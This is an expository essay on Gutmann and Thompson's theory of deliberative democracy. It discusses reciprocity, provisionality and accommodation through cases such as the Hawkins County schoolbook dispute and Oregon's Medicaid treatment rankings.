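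Gutmann and Thompson use abortion to test impartiality. Opponents of abortion hold that the fetus is a person and that no one may kill an innocent person. Defenders of legal abortion hold that the fetus is only a potential person and that women have a basic liberty to control their own bodies. People on each side can understand and even share the other's principles, but neither side has proved its claim about the fetus. A majority committed to impartiality might therefore enforce an unproved view as though it had proved it, or it might keep abortion out of politics, as liberal states have tried to do with religious doctrine. Keeping abortion out of politics is not neutral, since abortion is legal wherever no law restricts it, and doing so would discourage people from looking for a better answer later.

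An impartialist might answer that she too can listen, be tolerant and admit mistakes. That seems right, and the two views differ mainly when she is sure she is right. Once she thinks her proof is complete, her view gives her no further duty to people who cannot follow it. Reciprocity would still require her to find a reason they can assess. She may fail, as both sides have over abortion. For such cases Gutmann and Thompson have separate rules of mutual respect, which they call principles of accommodation.

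### "Can accept" and "cannot reasonably reject"

Several philosophers proposed similar tests, and the differences in wording matter. T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, proposed his in a 1982 essay on what makes actions wrong. Cohen proposed his in the 1989 essay that gave deliberative democracy its early formulation, and Rawls proposed his in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Gutmann and Thompson used more than one wording.

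| Author | What has to pass | Wording of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon, 1982 | Rules for how people generally behave | "no one could reasonably reject" them as a basis for agreement |
| Cohen, 1989 | The results of collective decisions | They "could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals" |
| Rawls, 1993 | The essentials of a constitution | All citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse" them |
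| Gutmann and Thompson, 1996 | Reasons for moral claims in politics | Others who seek fair terms can accept them |
| Gutmann and Thompson, 2004 | Principles behind such reasons | People who seek fair terms "cannot reasonably reject" them |

A plan that everyone could accept may still be one that someone could reasonably reject. For example, a town could bury all its waste beside a hamlet of forty families, who would have to live with the smell and the lorries, or spread it over four well-sealed sites, which would add a small yearly charge to every household's bill. The families are unusually public-spirited and could accept the single site without being confused or bullied, so the plan passes if the test is whether everyone could accept it. But it fails if the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject it, because any of the families could reasonably refuse when the alternative would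 cost the other households so little.

Scanlon chose the negative wording because some people are willing to make sacrifices that nobody has a right to demand of them. A test based on what people could accept would let others place burdens on the most generous. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a rule, we have to compare her complaint with the complaints others would have under the alternatives.

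Rawls's wording would probably lead to the same verdict as Scanlon's, because the other residents could not reasonably expect the families to endorse the single site. However, he limited his test to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it would not normally apply to rubbish. The verdict under Cohen's wording is debatable. Equals could agree to the single site, but it is hard to see why the forty families would, except out of generosity.

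Gutmann and Thompson's wording is harder to apply because they test reasons, which can be stated more or less completely. If the council says only that the single site is cheaper, the families can accept this as a relevant consideration, since they pay taxes too. If it gives its full reason, that a few people may bear a heavy burden to save others a small sum, the families can reasonably reject the principle. The result depends on how much of its reasoning the council has to state, so the test is demanding only if opponents can press for the rest.

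"Cannot reasonably reject" also has two meanings in their work. They call abortion a deliberative disagreement because neither position can reasonably be rejected, although each side rejects the other's. Here they must mean that neither side can dismiss the other as unreasonable. Scanlon meant that nobody has good grounds to refuse a rule as the basis for living together, and it would be strange if two contradictory laws both met that standard. Citizens can use the weaker meaning to decide whom to respect, but they would need the stronger one to decide which law to pass.

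The tests also differ in what people may say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* says that philosophers use such tests to judge individual citizens' conduct as well as rules and laws. For Rawls, citizens have a moral duty of civility to rely on public reasons when they defend policies and decide how to vote. In *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons*, Thompson remarked that this seems an odd duty, rather like swearing to tell only part of the truth. The same could be said of his own theory with Gutmann, and on more occasions, because they apply reciprocity to moral claims in politics generally, not only to constitutional questions.

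Philosophers also disagree about whether citizens need to share a reason for supporting a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, consensus theorists say public justifications consist of shared or accessible reasons, while convergence theorists allow people to support a law for their own reasons. A churchgoer may want shops to close on Sundays because it is the Sabbath, and a trade unionist because shop workers need a common day off. For a convergence theorist, that may be enough to justify the law to both of them. Gutmann and Thompson are closer to the consensus theorists, and would expect the churchgoer to offer a reason that the unionist could also assess.

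### Six principles

Reciprocity is the first of six principles in *Democracy and Disagreement*, and with publicity and accountability it governs how people deliberate. Publicity requires officials and citizens to give their reasons in the open, and anyone who wants secrecy to justify it publicly. Accountability requires officials to answer to everyone their decisions bind or seriously affect, including people who cannot vote for them.

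The remaining principles concern what a majority may decide. Basic liberty protects people's control over their bodies and their consciences. Basic opportunity entitles people to what they need for a decent life, such as adequate health care and schooling. Fair opportunity requires society to distribute valuable positions, such as skilled jobs, without discrimination. Other deliberative democrats dispute whether these principles belong in a theory of democracy.

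A case from Oregon shows why Gutmann and Thompson wanted more than rules for discussion. In the early 1990s a state commission ranked several hundred medical treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, to decide which ones Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for. Capping a tooth ranked well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry the commission held community meetings, revised its proposals in response, and produced a list that most observers thought was better.

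Gutmann and Thompson think the worst fault in the scheme was that only poor people were eligible for the insurance, so rationing meant that some poor people would lose treatment to other poor people while everyone else lost nothing. Participants who saw this had to appeal to a principle of justice that not everyone accepted and ask for a larger budget, which was not on the agenda. The legislators did find more money once they saw which treatments they would have to cut. Few of the poor citizens whom the scheme would affect most came to the meetings, a failure of accountability that even a perfectly reciprocal exchange among those who did come would not have corrected.

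Some of the 1987 theory remains in this list. The adequate education that Gutmann thought communities owed every child looks like a case of basic opportunity, and fair opportunity extends nondiscrimination from schools to jobs. Nonrepression is not listed separately, but basic liberty covers some of what it protected, and the demand that every decision stay open to challenge covers more. The idea that ordinary people, rather than philosophers, should decide also remains.

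The test for reasons is new, and it applies to all laws. A school board might move the start of the school year to a date that the majority's scripture calls blessed. The move denies no child an educational good and removes no book from the library, so it breaks neither of the 1987 rules. Under reciprocity, the board has still wronged the minority unless it can offer a reason such as the harvest or the weather. The decision stands, but the minority has a complaint that Gutmann's earlier theory did not clearly give them.

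The grounds of the theory also shifted. In 1987 Gutmann limited majorities mainly for the sake of children, who will need to be able to deliberate when their turn comes to rule. That argument cannot explain why a majority owes reasons to adults it has outvoted. The 1996 book bases that duty on mutual respect between people who must live under the same laws now. Pamental treats the two books as one theory, saying that a commitment to conscious social reproduction implies a commitment to reaching agreement by deliberation. This holds only with the duty of justification that reciprocity adds, so the later book develops the earlier one but does not follow from it alone.

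### The Hawkins County readers

Both theories bear on a dispute over schoolbooks. In 1983 the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series for grades one to eight. Vicki Frost, who had three children in the county's schools, found a story about mental telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. According to Casebriefs' *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board Of Education*, she found other themes that offended her religious beliefs, spoke to other people about them, and persuaded the principal to allow an alternative reading programme for those who objected. The board then voted unanimously to end the alternative programme.

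Seven fundamentalist Christian families sued. According to Education Week (1987), they believed the books as a whole promoted feminism, religious tolerance and situational ethics, the view that right and wrong depend on circumstances. They cited more than 400 passages, according to Time's *Going Back to the Books*. They thought one, a story about a Catholic settlement in New Mexico, taught Catholicism. In another, a boy cooked while a girl read. They also objected to an extract from Anne Frank's diary suggesting that unorthodox belief in God may be better than none, and to a passage on the Renaissance belief in human dignity.

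In October 1986 the trial judge, Thomas Hull, ruled that merely exposing the children to the books violated their right to the free exercise of religion, and ordered the board to let the parents teach reading at home. Three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously reversed him in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987). They noted that the families had produced no student or teacher to testify that the school made pupils affirm or deny any belief.

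Gutmann and Thompson asked whether the parents had given their fellow citizens a good reason, not whether the books violated the Constitution. They concluded that the parents had not. The parents' argument depended on accepting that the Bible forbids children to see boys cooking or to read about human dignity. Citizens of a pluralist society can reject such values, and Gutmann and Thompson think they should, because a society that protects everyone's basic liberties has to teach respect for human dignity. They also thought the parents' factual claims were weak, since it is far from clear that reading about a religion makes children more likely to convert to it.

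They add that the two rival principles would have worked badly in this case. If the board had bargained, it might have given way to determined parents whatever the merits of their argument. Under impartiality, each side would have confronted the other with a complete view of the good life that the other rejected.

The verdict is less secure than they suggest, because reciprocity is a test for claims that bind other people. The parents could no longer stop other children from reading the books, and they asked for an exemption. Education Week (1986) described Judge Hull's order as allowing them to "opt out". The board was the one binding others, so one might expect it to owe the reasons.

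According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced on Justia, the parents agreed with the board that their children needed to learn critical reading, meaning the ability to evaluate and compare what one reads, but denied that they needed these particular books to learn it. To answer them, the board has to argue that future citizens should also learn how their neighbours live. Parents who want their Catholic and secular neighbours to tolerate their own faith could accept that reason, if they are seeking fair terms. It is harder to say whether it justifies this set of books for every child.

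William Galston, an American political theorist who worked in the Clinton White House, thinks the state should have accommodated such families. A review of his work in *The Christian Century* describes his principle of maximum accommodation, under which the state should make room for believers "whenever possible". Galston argues that real civic unity rests on unforced consent, and he doubts that children will learn toleration if the state forces it on their parents. *Liberal Pluralism*, another review, which shares its title with his 2002 book, reports that he would have schools offer readings that do not challenge parents' religious beliefs but allow them to insist on the skills that informed citizens need. In Hawkins County, the children would have read different books but taken the same reading tests.

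Part of Galston's argument is a plausible and testable prediction. A family that loses may take its children out of the public schools altogether, and the children will then meet fewer people unlike themselves than if they had only gone to another room for reading. Hauptli, whose course notes on Gutmann appeared earlier, wonders whether public schools could set their curricula deliberatively at all if parents who dislike the result had nowhere else to send their children.

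The philosopher Martha Nussbaum sides with the board. Hauptli (2023), in *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education*, quotes her reply to fellow philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in which she accused him of giving too much weight to freedom in this case and too little to the good of society. She thinks that future citizens of a pluralistic society should learn that other ways of life exist and how to imagine them, so a parent who says that the Bible contains all her children need to know is not being reasonable as a citizen. Nussbaum compares this parent to a racist one, whose objections schools do not accommodate when they teach against racism. The comparison is unfair to parents who wanted their children kept out of a lesson and did not want to oppress anyone.

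Gutmann and Thompson's own principles support a better reply, that parents do not have unlimited authority to bind their children. A child who reads only what her parents already believe will find it hard to judge other people's reasons later, and she has had no say in the matter. Galston's principle also has a drawback outside the schools. The American Prospect's *Liberal Pluralism* objects that it heavily favors particular communities over fairly made democratic laws, which courts have usually presumed legitimate even when they burden some groups.

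Who is right depends on what an alternative reader would have contained. If milder stories about Catholics and working mothers had satisfied the families, the board should have kept the arrangement that the principal had already made, since it would have been little trouble and taught much the same lesson. But some of their objections were to the mere presence of a Catholic settlement or a boy at a stove, and no book could satisfy those and still show children how their neighbours live. Gutmann and Thompson were probably right about the most sweeping objections, but too quick to judge the whole request by them.

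*Moving beyond Mozert* argues that the Mozert case has misled theorists of education. According to the article, they have focused on choosing between teaching children to tolerate diversity and protecting the illiberal commitments of some communities, and neither approach is wholly satisfying. The case has also, it argues, kept their attention on what a curriculum should contain.

American law has since moved towards the parents. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court considered storybooks with gay and transgender characters that schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, used with young children. As in Hawkins County, the authorities had first let families opt out and then stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains that the Court voted six to three to order the schools to allow opt-outs while the case went on. The majority held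 that when teaching substantially interferes with a child's religious development, the government must show that its policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that mere exposure to objectionable ideas doesn't violate anyone's religious freedom, which is close to what the appeal judges had said in 1987.

The Supreme Court's decision puts the duty to give reasons on the school, where Gutmann and Thompson's own theory arguably should have put it, but it does not show that they were wrong about what citizens owe one another. Montgomery County said that so many children were leaving that lessons suffered, and that those who stayed might feel stigmatised. The majority pointed out that the county already let pupils out of sex education and some other activities. The moral and empirical requirements call for this kind of scrutiny, and the board's reasons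 did not withstand it.

### Schooling as training in reasons

In the preface to Princeton's new 1999 edition of *Democratic Education*, Gutmann connected the book to the theory she had worked out with Thompson. She wrote that citizens and their representatives "owe one another justifications for the laws that collectively bind them". Insofar as they fail to give morally defensible ones, she added, their government treats people as passive subjects. She called this exchange of reasons "an ongoing process of mutual justification". Gutmann and Thompson (2002) used the phrase again in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, an essay on what sets deliberative democracy apart.

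This changes the purpose of schools, or at least how Gutmann describes it. Public education now matters because it "develops the capacity to deliberate among all children as future free and equal citizens". In 1987 her example of the Brooklyn history class showed students practising argument with people whose differences they respected. In light of the preface, a student who defends the bombing of Hiroshima is also learning to find reasons her classmates could accept, and to notice when she could accept theirs.

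Pamental had connected the two books a year before Gutmann did, and he went further into what such a pupil would need. She must be able to tell whether a moral claim is compatible with other people's beliefs, and know the general rules for weighing evidence, including when to trust an authority. She must also be able to argue from commitments she does not hold, by working out what follows from them. And she has to want to do all this, which is a matter of character. A school could test the reasoning fairly easily, but a pupil who argues well from someone else's premises may still not care whether the terms are fair.

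The new description also makes the Hawkins County dispute harder to settle. The appeal judges upheld the use of the readers because the school had not made anyone affirm a belief. A school that trains children to give and weigh reasons has to do more than expose them to other beliefs. It has to ask the Frost children what a Catholic settler might say in his own defence, and whether they find it convincing. Gutmann thinks this is the best thing a school can do for them as future citizens, but their mother would find it worse than the stories.

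Gutmann also wrote in the preface that decision-makers should be accountable to the people their decisions affect most. When a school board chooses books, those people are the pupils. They can't vote, and the youngest can hardly follow the board's reasons. The board can justify its choice to their parents now, but to the children only later, and only if their schooling has made them able to judge it.

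## Deciding when disagreement remains, 1990–2004

Citizens can meet the moral and empirical requirements of reciprocity and still want different laws. Everyone in the town may agree that there are good reasons for both the road and the clinic, but the council has money for only one. Gutmann and Thompson accept much of the case for aggregation, the obvious method of settling the matter by counting preferences, but they reject it as a basis for democracy.

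### The case for counting preferences, and the case against

*What Deliberative Democracy Means* credits aggregation with producing definite results, which are most useful in disputes that no exchange of reasons will end. Few people object to its procedures, and the winners can say that the result reflects what most citizens want. Aggregation also takes people's preferences as given, which makes it less paternalistic than asking people to defend them.

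Gutmann and Thompson say only that the results are definite "at least in principle". Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports majority voting, also found a problem with it. Suppose the town adds a school to its options, and its voters form three equal groups. One prefers the clinic to the road and the road to the school. Another prefers the road to the school and the school to the clinic. The third prefers the school to the clinic and the clinic to the road. Two thirds of the voters then prefer the clinic to the road, the road to the school, and the school to the clinic. If the council first votes between the clinic and the road, the clinic wins and then loses to the school. If it first votes between the road and the school, the road wins and then loses to the clinic. Aggregative theorists have rules for breaking such cycles, but somebody has to choose a rule, and counting the same preferences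 again won't settle that choice.

Gutmann and Thompson's main objection is still that aggregation carries over inequalities of power. People who have never had a doctor nearby may not think to ask for one, and landowners can pay for leaflets. Gutmann and Thompson complain that aggregation offers no principle for judging whether the existing distribution of power is fair, and no process through which people might change their minds about it. They don't claim that it is always unfair. On the aggregative view, parties compete for votes as firms compete for customers, so a campaign is a kind of advertising in which nobody needs to answer an argument.

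Gutmann and Thompson also object that citizens cannot use aggregation to challenge the method itself. An analyst can count a resident's preference for the clinic, but not her opinion that the council should not decide by adding up preferences. Aggregation also handles preferences that convert easily into money better than values that don't. Governments sometimes have to put a price on life and health, but Gutmann and Thompson think the price leaves out part of what life and health are worth.

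A majoritarian could answer that citizens may hold a referendum on the voting system. But the system would change only if most of them already wanted it to, and the majority would not have to reply to the minority. The objection about power is harder to use against aggregation alone, because discussions also begin among people with unequal money, education and confidence, as critics of deliberation have often pointed out. Whether exchanging reasons reduces the effect of those inequalities is partly a question of fact, and the case Gutmann and Thompson examine most closely is Oregon's attempt to ration health care.

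### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant. His family relied on Medicaid, and the Oregon legislature had stopped paying for transplants earlier that year. He died in December, after much publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, responded by proposing to cover everyone below the poverty line, but only for the treatments that did the most good. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) explains that a legislature that wants to spend less on Medicaid can drop people from it, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought dropping people was the worst choice, and he believed that low payments already led many doctors to refuse Medicaid patients.

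The legislature passed his plan in 1989. It created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments by priority, and kept the decision about how far down the list the state would pay. The eleven commissioners were five physicians, four consumer members, a public health nurse and a social worker (Perry and Hotze 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*).

Oregonians saw the first list, of about 2,000 procedures, in May 1990. It ranked tooth caps above appendix operations. A cost-benefit formula can produce such a result even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a cap costs $40 and does 1 unit of good, while an operation costs $5,000 and does 100 units of good by saving a life. The cap costs $40 per unit and the operation $50, so the cap ranks higher. For the price of the operation, the state could cap 125 teeth and do 125 units of good. A utilitarian has to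 explain what is wrong with capping the teeth instead, while most other people think the patient with appendicitis obviously comes first.

After a public outcry, the commission abandoned the list. Gutmann and Thompson say it could then have treated the result of a survey or referendum as final, but it saw that public opinion on such a complicated issue was unformed and would depend on how the question was worded. Instead, they say, it turned to community meetings, where it asked people to think in the "first person plural", as members of a state with a shared interest in health care.

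The order of events was different, which weakens the contrast. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, reports that the commission held eleven public hearings and forty-seven town meetings, and ran a telephone survey, before it settled the first ranking. It used what it learned to build a scale of well-being, which it then used to calculate cost-effectiveness. The formula that favoured tooth caps therefore already drew on the public's discussion of its values.

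The commissioners repaired the list largely by their own judgement. They sorted treatments into seventeen categories and ranked the categories by thirteen criteria, which closely resembled the values that people had raised at the meetings, such as prevention, quality of life and benefit to many people. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that do little or nothing for the patient's quality of life last. The commissioners then moved individual items by hand where the ranking looked unreasonable. They took standards from the meetings and learned from the outcry that their first attempt had failed, but this was not the same as citizens and officials reasoning together to produce a better list.

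A defender of cost-benefit analysis may add that Oregon never gave it a fair trial. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the lists with published estimates of the treatments' cost-effectiveness. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the 1990 list, which came from the formula, scored −0.08, and the 1991 list, which relied more on judgement, scored 0.39. Oregon's experience is therefore poor evidence against a well-conducted cost-benefit analysis. But the objection in the example of the 125 teeth still stands, because better data would not give the patient with appendicitis a reason why small benefits to many others should outweigh her life.

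In 1991 the legislature voted to fund the first 587 of the 709 items and raised Medicaid spending by 10 per cent, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The plan also needed federal permission, which the first Bush administration refused in 1992 on the ground that the list undervalued the quality of life of people with disabilities. Bodenheimer calls this ground "somewhat questionable" and mentions suspicions that the president did not want to be labelled the "rationing president" in an election year. Still, the objection raises a problem for anyone who takes preferences as given. If people who have never lived with a disability imagine it as worse than disabled people find it, a scale built from their answers will introduce that mistake into the ranking.

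The commission drew up another list, based on how likely a patient was to die or be left disabled with and without each treatment. Although the method was entirely different, 85 per cent of the items kept almost the same rank. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994. By 1997 it had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid.

Gutmann and Thompson credit the year of deliberation with the larger budget, which somewhat lessened the unfairness of rationing care only for the poor. Legislators may have added the money because they were persuaded or because they were afraid. As Perry and Hotze point out, the plan moved responsibility from obscure Medicaid officials to legislators, who would have to answer for the next Coby Howard. An aggregative democrat would say the legislators were thinking of the next election. Gutmann and Thompson can accept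 much of this, since accountability is one of their own principles, but because fear could also explain the larger budget, it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

According to Bodenheimer, two thirds of those who came to the community meetings were health care providers, two thirds were college graduates, and only 5 per cent received Medicaid. Organisations that represented Medicaid patients took an active part in the commission's work, but most of the people whom the commission asked to say "we" were not going to depend on the list. Gutmann and Thompson say that the process exposed this defect and made it clearer that poor citizens should be better represented in future. That is true, but it did not help those who had already missed their chance to speak about the first lists.

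### Deliberative disagreement

Oregon's legislators could reduce their disagreement by finding more money, but no comparable resource would reduce disagreement over abortion. In a passage that an interviewer quoted to Gutmann in 2001, *Democracy and Disagreement* advises citizens to deliberate, "seeking moral agreement when they can, and maintaining mutual respect when they cannot". The second half of this advice applies to deliberative disagreements such as the one over abortion, where people who seek fair terms cannot reasonably reject either position.

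Gutmann and Thompson contrast abortion with racial segregation, about which people also disagreed, sometimes sincerely. Black citizens who sought fair terms of cooperation had no reason to accept a claim that they should live apart as inferiors, so anyone who sought such terms could reject it. Bitterness or length alone does not make a dispute a deliberative disagreement.

The distinction affects how people explain their opponents' views. A supporter of legal abortion who thinks the other side is simply wrong will look for the cause of the error in religious upbringing or hostility to women. If she regards the dispute as a deliberative disagreement, she has to consider their position on its merits. Gutmann and Thompson allow her to expose bad motives only if she can show that the position is justifiable mainly from the distorted viewpoint those motives produce.

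People who disagree about abortion also disagree about whether their disagreement is reasonable. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may think abortion no more open to reasonable dispute than infanticide. Someone who believes that a ban forces women to bear children against their will may think the ban as easy to reject as segregation. Gutmann and Thompson therefore need a way to classify the dispute without first deciding who is right, and they can use the two requirements of reciprocity to do so. Both sides can meet these requirements, but this doesn't necessarily force either side to accept the classification.

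Some deliberative democrats regard any lasting disagreement as a failure of either the citizens or their institutions. They draw on republican or communitarian thought and want deliberation to aim at a shared understanding of the common good, even if people seldom reach one. They think that if a society settles for fair terms, its members will not come to know one another's deepest convictions. Gutmann and Thompson reply that moral differences are so deep that a state could remove them only by repression. They think each side of a reasonable dispute is likely to be mistaken if it takes its view for the whole truth, but that people can learn from the partial truth in each view. Gutmann had made the same objection about repression to communitarians in 1993.

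### Principles of accommodation

Gutmann and Thompson's principles of accommodation set out how opponents in a deliberative disagreement should treat one another. Civic integrity requires a citizen to argue for a position because she believes it and not because it will win votes, to act on it if she gets the chance, and to accept what it implies in other cases. If she opposes abortion because she wants to protect innocent life, she should also care whether poor children have enough to eat. Civic magnanimity requires her to acknowledge that her opponents' position is a moral one and to be willing to change her mind.

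Magnanimity also calls for an economy of moral disagreement, which means justifying one's position in the way that rejects as little as possible of the opponent's. The citizen doesn't have to give up her position or compromise. Gutmann and Thompson say, for example, that an opponent of abortion should not deny other essential medical care to a woman who has had one, and that a supporter should not deny opponents the right to speak against it, even outside a clinic. People who disagree about one law can then work together on others. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, opponents and supporters of the war could cooperate on reconstruction, but less easily if supporters questioned the critics' patriotism or critics voted against money the troops needed.

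Gutmann and Thompson's most detailed example, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, is the dispute over same-sex unions. They suggest that the state should recognise same-sex and opposite-sex unions and give the partners the same legal rights, but should not require religious associations to recognise either kind. A church could still teach that marriage is for a man and a woman and that homosexual acts are sinful, and its members could still argue for this view in politics. This arrangement would respect both civic equality and religious freedom.

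They admit that the dispute would continue. Some citizens would want to forbid private associations to discriminate, and others would insist that the state call same-sex unions marriages. The second demand exposes a weakness in the compromise. If the state gives all couples the same rights but reserves the word "marriage" for opposite-sex couples, same-sex couples may ask why. Citizens could appeal to scripture, but that reason is inaccessible, or to the word's traditional use, which is a weak reason. The state could answer by calling every couple's legal status a union and leaving marriage to the churches. In 2015 the Supreme Court instead ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry on the same terms as opposite-sex couples, while churches remained free to refuse to hold the ceremony.

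Economising on moral disagreement is easier for people who already have most of what they want. Someone who can marry loses little by agreeing to postpone a decision on the definition of marriage, but a couple who cannot marry remain unable to while they wait. Gutmann and Thompson don't ask people to compromise over equal rights, which they regard as part of the principle of nondiscrimination. But they have to decide which parts of a dispute concern equal rights and which are suitable for accommodation, and the parties often disagree about that too.

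### Provisionality

Gutmann and Thompson give two reasons for keeping decisions provisional, or open to challenge. The first is that people are more likely to accept a decision they oppose if they can hope to change it. The second is that people make mistakes, and later evidence may show that a decision that looked sound was not. Gutmann and Thompson say that most deliberative democrats neglect this part of the theory.

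Gutmann and Thompson apply the requirement to their own principles as well as to laws. The principles are morally provisional, because new philosophical arguments or evidence may give people reason to change them, and politically provisional, because citizens and their representatives may change them through actual deliberation. This differs from the usual admission by theorists that they could be wrong, because a deliberative democrat who changes her mind about what basic liberty includes still has the same theory, whereas a utilitarian who comes to believe that equality matters more than total welfare has abandoned utilitarianism.

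A citizen cannot question all the principles at once, so she has to hold most of them fixed while she uses them to examine one. Publicity, for example, seems to require that voters know whatever bears on an official's work. If the official has a history of psychiatric illness, publicity may conflict with the personal integrity that basic liberty protects. Citizens who think the case through may decide to limit publicity, using one of the theory's principles to revise another.

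This leaves many questions settled in practice. Gutmann and Thompson compare reciprocity in politics with replication in science. Scientists establish a result by repeating it publicly, but there is no point in continuing to test one as well confirmed as the law of gravity. Similarly, citizens don't need to debate slavery in every generation. The case for abolishing it has met every challenge so far, and there is no reason to think it could not meet new ones.

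Gutmann and Thompson applied this to their own verdict on the Hawkins County schoolbooks. Galston argued that reciprocity itself supported the parents. He imagined a parent telling the others that they would want the same exemption for their children if they shared her beliefs, and that she would gladly grant it to them if their positions were reversed. Gutmann and Thompson called this a better argument than any the parents or their supporters had made. They still thought a court should not order the exemption, because parents could then claim one from any part of the public curriculum, however basic. But they accepted that Galston's argument would carry more weight at a school board meeting, and that the board could use its discretion to look for a way of teaching that everyone could accept. This position is more generous to the parents than their first verdict, and it is the kind of revision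 their theory recommends.

Gutmann and Thompson also use political provisionality to answer an objection from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. *Democracy and Disagreement* argues for definite conclusions about welfare, health care and other matters. Schauer said that if he accepts these arguments, he has the right answers without any public deliberation, and if he rejects them, he has no reason to accept the deliberation the book recommends. Gutmann and Thompson reply that their conclusions are hypotheses about what citizens ought to accept, to be tested in a real debate among the people who will live under the law. A better argument would refute such a hypothesis, but a majority vote against welfare for young mothers would not. Principles that are right in general may be wrong for a particular case, and a philosopher working alone may not notice. The reply is fair, because Schauer's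 dilemma assumes that one must accept or reject a book's arguments whole, but it doesn't explain what to do when the real debate goes badly.

Not everything is provisional. Deliberative democrats can revise what reciprocity means, but they cannot accept the claim that politics is only a matter of power. Gutmann and Thompson ask who would listen to someone who made this claim, since people looking for fair terms have no reason to and people who have given up looking don't need to. The argument works against someone who wants to persuade the rest of us, but not against someone who has power and sees no need to persuade anyone.

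Some decisions are also hard to reopen. After the invasion of Iraq, Americans could keep arguing about whether it was justified, but they could not undo it. Gutmann and Thompson say only that the argument might influence later choices, including the next election. Reopening a decision can also hurt the people it once helped. In 2003 Oregon introduced or raised premiums for many of the people it had added to Medicaid. According to Perry and Hotze, enrolment in their programme fell from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000. Provisionality keeps a law open to challenge by everyone, including people who think it spends too much on the poor.

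### Procedure against substance

Gutmann and Thompson reject pure proceduralism, the view that the principles of democratic theory should cover only how citizens make laws, including the conditions for doing so fairly, such as equal suffrage and free political speech. On this view, if a majority meets these conditions and decides, after a long, open and fair debate, that everyone must worship according to its religion, the law is justified. Gutmann and Thompson object that the majority has attacked the personal integrity of people who don't share its faith and cannot justify the law to them. Their theory therefore includes basic liberty and the two principles of opportunity, which are substantive.

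Proceduralists usually dislike such a law too, but they object to letting a theorist rule it out in advance. They argue that citizens in a democracy have the authority to make laws, and that a theorist who writes religious freedom or health care into the definition of democracy takes these questions away from citizens, even if her answers are correct.

A proceduralist can also try to protect liberty as a condition of fair procedure. This works easily for free speech, since people cannot debate a law if the state silences some of them. Gutmann and Thompson doubt that it works for religious freedom, because a man forced to attend a church he rejects can still speak and vote. If the proceduralist counts religious freedom as a condition anyway, she has adopted a substantive principle without admitting it. Gutmann's 1987 argument for limiting majorities has the same difficulty, and gives less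 protection to adults whose liberty has little to do with politics than to children at school.

Some proceduralists make a more modest case for majority rule, that it keeps the peace or makes decisions legitimate, and they admit that a majority may act unjustly. Gutmann and Thompson reply that these proceduralists can say the law on worship may be unjust, but their theory gives them no way to show that it is.

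Gutmann and Thompson derive their substantive principles from reciprocity. A law that violates a person's integrity cannot be justified to that person, so reciprocity requires basic liberty. They derive the two principles of opportunity in the same way. They also point out that procedural principles have moral content. Anyone who prefers majority rule to minority rule must have a moral reason, probably that people are free and equal, and this reason also supports religious freedom. Citizens can reasonably disagree about what publicity and accountability mean, as they can about liberty, so procedural principles are just as open to dispute as substantive ones.

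These arguments show that procedure has no special claim to neutrality, but they don't settle the question of authority. Gutmann and Thompson answer it by treating principles as provisional. They argue that citizens may revise both procedural and substantive principles through deliberation, so neither kind has priority. A theorist who proposes basic liberty is therefore contributing to the debate, not trying to close it.

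Provisionality answers the charge that theorists want to rule, but it doesn't settle who should prevail before any revision takes place. The minority in the town must know whether to go to church this Sunday. If a court strikes down the law, the principle of basic liberty has limited the majority, which gains little comfort from knowing that the principle may change later. If the law stands until the majority repeals it, basic liberty is only an argument that citizens may use against it, and a pure proceduralist can accept that. Gutmann and Thompson would surely want the minority to be free to stay at home. They can justify this because the majority has no acceptable reason for its law, but that justification comes from the substance of reciprocity, not from provisionality.

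Provisionality is more useful when the content of a principle is unclear. Nearly everyone accepts that people should have basic opportunities, but citizens disagree about whether these include an organ transplant at public expense. Oregon refused to pay for transplants in 1987, and its later plan covered them. Treating basic opportunity as binding but open to interpretation avoids the mistakes of letting a theorist settle such a question for good and of assuming that the legislature's choice was right because it had voted. Gutmann and Thompson disagree with proceduralists mainly when a majority rejects the core of a liberty, and in those cases they defend the liberty.

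### Why deliberation still needs a vote

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson admit that deliberation also has no natural way to reach a definite conclusion unless everyone agrees, which seldom happens. It "must rely on other procedures, most notably voting, which in themselves are not deliberative". In Oregon, for example, the commission recommended a list, and a majority of the legislature decided how much of it the state would pay for.

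The theory thus begins by rejecting aggregation but allows it at the end. Citizens may end a discussion by any method that they can justify in a deliberative forum. Gutmann and Thompson think this is an advantage. Because the theory doesn't prescribe one way to decide, nobody can claim that a result is right simply because it came from the approved method. They say, for example, that no procedure should be able to justify a war of aggression.

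This seems to lead to a regress, since people may also disagree about how to decide and need a procedure to settle that. In practice they start with the procedures they have and change them one at a time, much as the deliberative democrat revises her principles. A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide when the discussion is over. Before the invasion of Iraq, some people wanted to give the United Nations inspectors time to finish their work, but President Bush decided it was time to act. Whoever can stop a debate can do so while winning it. Gutmann and Thompson's principles allow citizens to hold that person to account afterwards, but they contain no rule about how long discussion must last.

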